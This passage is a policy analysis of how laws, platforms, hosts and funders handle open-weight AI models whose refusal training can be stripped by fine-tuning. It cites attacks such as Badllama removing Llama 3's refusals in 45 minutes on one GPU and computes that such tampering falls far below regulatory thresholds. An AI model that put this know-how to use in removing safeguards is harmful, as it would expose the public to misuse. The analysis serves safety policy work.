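|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Leave out dangerous knowledge, test a stripped copy, release in stages | EU: assess and reduce serious risks from the largest models. California: publish a safety plan and follow it | Mostly trains refusals and tests the model as released |
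| Whoever modifies the model | Restore refusals, test again, label the change | Almost nothing specific to small modifications | Ranges from careful adaptation to publishing stripped copies |
| Hosting platform | Label, restrict or delete stripped models | EU: act on notices of illegal content | Hugging Face lists thousands of them |
| Company that runs models | Check customers, filter answers, keep records | Little that is specific to stripped models | Ranges from filtering to keeping no records of use |
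| Public institute | Test stripped copies before release | No power to stop a release | Tests some models, mainly as hosted |
| Funder | Pay for attacks, defences and shared tests | Nothing specific | Supports much of the published research |

### Europe's rules

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has applied to companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. They must document their models, give information to businesses that build on those models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses a "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them with adversarial attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

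Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty and the duty to inform businesses, but not from the duties on copyright and training data. Models with systemic risk get no exemption. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also restrict the exemption to genuinely free licences. Llama 2's licence, which required the largest companies to request separate permission, would not qualify.

The exemption therefore has little to do with refusals. It removes paperwork for smaller open models, and the basic duties would not have made their developers test a fine-tuned copy anyway. The threshold for systemic risk matters more. A common estimate of training computation multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens and by six. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives

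$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

A new model of that size would fall below the threshold, so its developer would have no general duty to test it against attackers unless the Commission designated it as a systemic risk on other grounds.

Above the threshold, companies can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way. The code's chapter on safety and security calls for safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and for companies to consider how they release the model.

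No other rule in force comes as close to requiring tamper resistance, but the code does not specify how much fine-tuning a safeguard should withstand or how much an attacker should have to spend to remove it. A strict reading would bar anyone from publishing the weights of a model that is safe only because it refuses harmful requests, since no known method stops a determined attacker from removing refusals. A developer that reads the code loosely could do what its competitors do and call that sufficient. The phrase "reasonable care" in California's SB 1047 left the same question open, but the Commission can settle it for the code through enforcement, without having to wait for a disaster.

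The code also exempts a developer from the commitment to protect its weights if a more capable model is already available to download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little, but it means that each stronger open release reduces the protection the code requires for weaker closed models.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, anyone who modifies someone else's model becomes a provider, with a provider's duties for the modification, if the change took more than one third of the computation used to train the original.

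Removing refusals is nowhere near that. *Badllama 3* stripped the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 in 45 minutes on one GPU. Suppose the GPU performed $10^{15}$ operations a second throughout, which is about the peak rate of Nvidia's H100 and more than it would manage in practice. The line divided by the attack is then

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{3} \times 6.3 \times 10^{24}}{45 \times 60 \times 10^{15}} = \frac{2.1 \times 10^{24}}{2.7 \times 10^{18}} \approx 780{,}000$$

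Someone could therefore strip the model's safety training more than 700,000 times before using enough computation to count as a provider. If a modifier cannot find out how much computation the original model took, the guidelines set the limit at a third of the relevant threshold. For an ordinary general-purpose model the threshold is $10^{23}$, so the limit is about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$, still 12,000 times more than the attack used.

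Restoring missing knowledge takes more training, but still far less than the one-third threshold. The longest attacks in Deep Ignorance used 305 million tokens, on models trained on 550 billion. A third of 550 billion is about 183 billion, or 600 times the length of those attacks.

The Commission's threshold measures how much work a modifier does, which is a poor guide to how much safety the modifier removes. The rule still makes sense for its main purpose, because thousands of businesses adapt models to their own needs, and a threshold low enough to cover Badllama would also cover a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its clinical notes. A test based on effects, such as a large fall in the refusal rate, would measure the loss of safety more directly. It would also cover some of those hospitals, because training on harmless data can weaken refusals, but they would at least learn that their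 training had done so.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive has no such threshold. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so a hobbyist who uploads a model with its safety training removed for free is probably exempt, while a company that sells access to one probably is not. A victim would still have to prove that the model was defective and caused the injury, which will be difficult when the immediate cause was another person's crime. No court has yet applied the directive to such a case.

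### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is a narrower successor to the vetoed SB 1047. It covers developers who train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model before deploying it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

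SB 53 counts a developer's own later fine-tuning towards its total of training operations. An outsider who removes the safety training from a finished model does not become a frontier developer, because that person has used far fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. SB 1047 would have kept the original developer responsible for cheap derivatives, but SB 53 has no equivalent provision. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on large developers of frontier models.

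SB 53 mainly holds companies to what they publish. A developer whose plan included fine-tuning attacks on its own model would have to carry them out or face a penalty, but a developer whose plan didn't include them could release the weights without running any, provided it was honest about what it had done. The law may still improve on what came before, because outsiders can now compare the plans and ask why a company that publishes weights never tested a copy with its safety training removed.

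### The White House framework

Federal policy has favoured open models since President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, the plan called open models vital for innovation, academic research and secure adoption. The plan also directed CAISI, the US testing body that later examined Kimi K3, to check frontier Chinese models for Communist Party narratives and censorship. Those checks cover only the model as released.

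On 3 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of frontier models before release. Companies may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they publish it, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* explains. Anthropic had added to the pressure for such a scheme in April, when it warned that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities.

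Nine days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at login, so it disabled both models worldwide. The legal basis for treating access to a hosted model as an export is open to dispute, but the government was already able to get two closed models shut off with one letter to one company. It could not have done the same with a model that people had already downloaded.

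Officials presented the finished testing framework to companies on 4 August. The White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Its contents are known only from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, neither of which it clearly defines. The framework also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once they are released.

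The first accounts described the exemption differently. Ramkumar's Wall Street Journal report, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026), described an exemption for open models made by American companies, such as Nvidia's. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, added that officials had told companies that Chinese open models would not face testing either. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models, so the exemption may not be permanent.

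The framework's exemption seems backwards for tamper resistance because it leaves out the models for which early testing matters most. Nobody can withdraw an open model after release, so a test can change the outcome only if it is done before then.

Officials had reasons for leaving open models out of the framework. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" to play, and that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. A voluntary framework also cannot bind Chinese companies such as Moonshot. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". This second reason does not explain why the framework leaves out American open models whose developers took part in the talks.

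A better defence is that testing closed models would give the government some warning of what open ones will soon be able to do, so it would know roughly what to prepare for. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. These tests would not show how easily a given open model's refusals can be removed, or whether its developer had left out dangerous knowledge.

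TechCentral.ie reported that Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, said the United States lacked a predictable statutory process and that a voluntary scheme for closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few firms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed a regulator in which the industry would have a large say, modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers.

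### Congress after the midterm elections

Congress has treated open models mainly as a matter of competition. In September, lawmakers advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of using Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). That publicity may influence which model a business chooses, but it does little about tampering, since fine-tuning removes refusals from American and Chinese models alike.

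Democrats won both chambers in November, and more than half the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on advanced AI. The new version would override only less strict state laws, expand safety incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. None of these changes deals directly with models that outsiders modify.

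Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants liability rules, mandatory incident reports and government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The power to halt deployment would help with open-weight models mainly before their weights are published, because afterwards the government could only order American websites and hosts to stop offering them. Incident reports would also be limited, because a developer learns about misuse of a downloaded model only if somebody tells it.

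### Platforms and hosts

Hugging Face can see and remove models stripped of their safety training more easily than any other party. In Europe, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to act when someone notifies them of illegal content, but a model is not illegal merely because it does not refuse harmful requests. In most cases, the platform therefore decides for itself whether to remove such a model. In 2022, it blocked downloads of a GPT-J model that somebody had trained on 4chan posts.

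Deleting every stripped model would have drawbacks. Researchers use them to measure how well refusals survive, as Young did when he compared his own edits with published ones, and security testers want models that will attempt an attack. Copies would also move to other sites. Hugging Face could instead require a login for these models, refuse to promote them in search results, or require each page to name the original model and describe the change. The last requirement would help with tracing a modified model back to its source, a problem that Casper and colleagues list among their research topics.

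Nvidia, which confirmed in September that it was buying Hugging Face, has reasons both to allow and to restrict models whose safety training has been removed. It publishes open models and sells the chips on which people run other developers' models, so it benefits when downloads grow. But it also has far more to lose than a small company if a model stripped of its safety training and downloaded from Hugging Face plays a part in an attack.

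Companies that run open models for paying customers have more control over how the models are used than the platforms do, because prompts pass through their machines. They include Amazon, Microsoft and specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 brief by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, points out that competition among these hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. A host that pays to check customers and review suspicious prompts then has trouble charging for it. Abliteration.ai has gone further and advertises that it keeps no records.

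Rules for hosts would affect the largest models most. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, so holding them in memory requires at least 20 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, which cost $80 an hour to rent at $4 per GPU. Few people own such equipment, so most users of a K3 with its safety training removed would depend on a company that rents out either the model or the hardware. A law requiring those companies to identify their customers and keep records would restore some of the oversight that a developer gives up by publishing the weights. It would not affect people who run 7-billion-weight models on their own laptops.

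A business that downloads a model takes on work that a provider would otherwise do. To keep refusals working, this includes adding filters and repeating the safety tests after any fine-tuning. The law firm Cooley warns general counsel in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) that open-weight models raise different legal and governance questions from hosted AI services and ordinary open-source software.

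### The research agenda and its funders

Casper and 21 colleagues published their list of 16 open problems in a machine-learning journal in March 2026. The group included Henderson, who had proposed self-destructing models in 2022, O'Brien, who had led Deep Ignorance, and Seger and Bommasani, who had been on opposite sides of the 2023–2024 argument about open release. Four were from Britain's AI Security Institute, one was from Hugging Face, and the rest were from universities, non-profits and one security start-up. None listed an affiliation with a company that trains leading models, though Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon had joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

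The agenda has five parts: choosing training data, training models to resist tampering, testing them under tampering, releasing them in stages, and tracing copies afterwards. Casper and colleagues compared it with four earlier overviews, including the Partnership on AI guide. All four cover the first two parts, and three cover the rest. Researchers had therefore largely agreed on the topics by 2025, but they lack results.

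Their definition covers only safeguards that apply to open-weight releases and that users cannot trivially disable. This excludes filters on answers, which many developers still describe as part of an open model's protection. The definition also gives funders a simple way to tell research on this problem from general safety work.

Some of the open problems explain why developers have been slow to adopt data filtering, the most promising safeguard. A developer may not learn that a filter failed until the end of a long training run, and then has to start again. Filters also have to work across many languages. Casper and colleagues also say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filtering, and whether a model could work out a dangerous skill from documents that a filter correctly judged harmless. Only experiments on large models can answer these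 questions, and few academic groups can afford to run them.

Casper and colleagues deliberately leave out non-technical measures, including usage policies, checks on customers, incident reporting and governance. They therefore say what should be developed but not who should have to use it. A technique for tracing modified models, for instance, will achieve little if no platform has a reason to adopt it.

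The affiliations also suggest who pays. The British government pays through its institute, which also took part in Deep Ignorance. Universities contribute staff and computers, and non-profits such as the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI depend largely on grants and donations. OpenAI paid for the gpt-oss test, but the leading developers, which have the most computing power, have otherwise published little about making models resist tampering.

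Espinel (2026), who runs the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, wants governments to invest in shared evaluation frameworks, red-teaming tools and reference datasets to support cyber defence. The same investment could pay for the standard tampering test that developers still lack.

Hedlin also makes a larger proposal: the federal government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set criteria for performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. He also wants federal agencies to favour secure American open models in their purchasing, and closed developers to sell rivals the right to train on their models' answers. He argues that the United States could then share better safeguards with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

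Paying on delivery suits tamper resistance because the government would not have to guess which method will succeed. But it would need a criterion that companies cannot meet with a weak test. If the criterion were the model's refusal rate at release, the government would be paying for more of the safeguards that already fail. A criterion based on how much an independent attacker must spend to undo the safeguard would be harder to game.

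### Should governments restrict open weights?

On 24 July 2026, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on hosted services, companies that favour open release made their case in a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts. The 25 original signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and IBM but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, according to The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The later list includes OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

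The signatories acknowledge the problem more directly than the Mozilla statement did in 2023. They write that released weights "are beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They still oppose prohibition, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that open models let many people find weaknesses and develop safeguards.

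Research on tampering supports the last argument. Outsiders found the faults in TAR because its inventors had released the code and models, and most of what we know about how refusals work comes from open models. EleutherAI, the research group that took part in Deep Ignorance, is among the signatories. Researchers can use these findings to improve later releases, but not to repair copies of models already released.

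The letter also asks for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This is reasonable for most products because it stops regulators from acting on speculation. It works less well for stripped models, because the harm is hard to trace and the models can't be recalled once it is discovered. Waiting for evidence may be acceptable for a fraud tool, but if a model helps someone build a biological weapon, the first demonstrated harm would be a disaster.

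The Business Software Alliance (BSA) takes a similar position. In 2024 it welcomed the NTIA report on open weights and asked for policies that distinguish between actors along the AI value chain. Espinel wrote in August 2026 that the question was whether organisations would keep the ability to choose between open and closed models, not which should win. In December the group again urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). BSA's members build products on both kinds of model, so they have good reason to want the choice. Many would also be the ones adding filters to a downloaded model.

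Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory government safety reviews for both open and closed models. This would close the gap in the White House framework and give the government a say before an open model is released, the only time it could still affect the release. Anthropic would gain commercially if reviews slowed its open rivals, but it would face the same reviews. The greater difficulty is that American law cannot make Moonshot submit a model before publishing it. A mandatory review could keep American hosts from running an unreviewed model and put pressure on companies that want American customers, but it could not stop people from downloading the model.

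Gupta, Fuller and Speer instead propose exchanging protection from antitrust law for open-weight releases. Leading American developers want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats, including Chinese companies copying their models. A developer that claimed it would have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Businesses could plan around the releases, and fewer would rely on Qwen or DeepSeek.

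The bargain would give outside evaluators a role they do not have under the White House framework. Its effect on safety would depend on what they tested. A schedule creates pressure to approve each model on time, and an evaluation of the model as released would miss what a copy with its refusals removed could do. If the evaluators removed the refusals first, better refusals would no longer help developers pass, so they would have a strong incentive to keep dangerous knowledge out of the versions they intended to publish.

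Others would regulate how people use models rather than the models themselves. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned code-sharing site, argues in *Helping policymakers weigh the benefits of open source AI* that regulators should look at complete AI systems and policies on their use, because restrictions on models would inhibit good uses more than they prevent crime. It also notes that the software around a model can expand or limit what the model does. This approach fits a bank's chatbot or a hospital's note-taking system, where an identifiable organisation controls the whole product. It works much less well against a person acting alone with a model whose safety training has been removed, because the law can usually reach that person only after the crime.

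A last group would regulate access to computing power. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. One chokepoint is remote access to chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres in other countries. Lawmakers are also considering a permanent ban on giving China remote access to the most advanced chips.

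These measures could slow the training of the next large Chinese model and make the biggest ones harder to run. They cannot stop people from removing a model's refusals, which takes less than an hour on one GPU. Making tampering itself harder requires changing what the model learns before release, and of the six parties only the original developer can do that.
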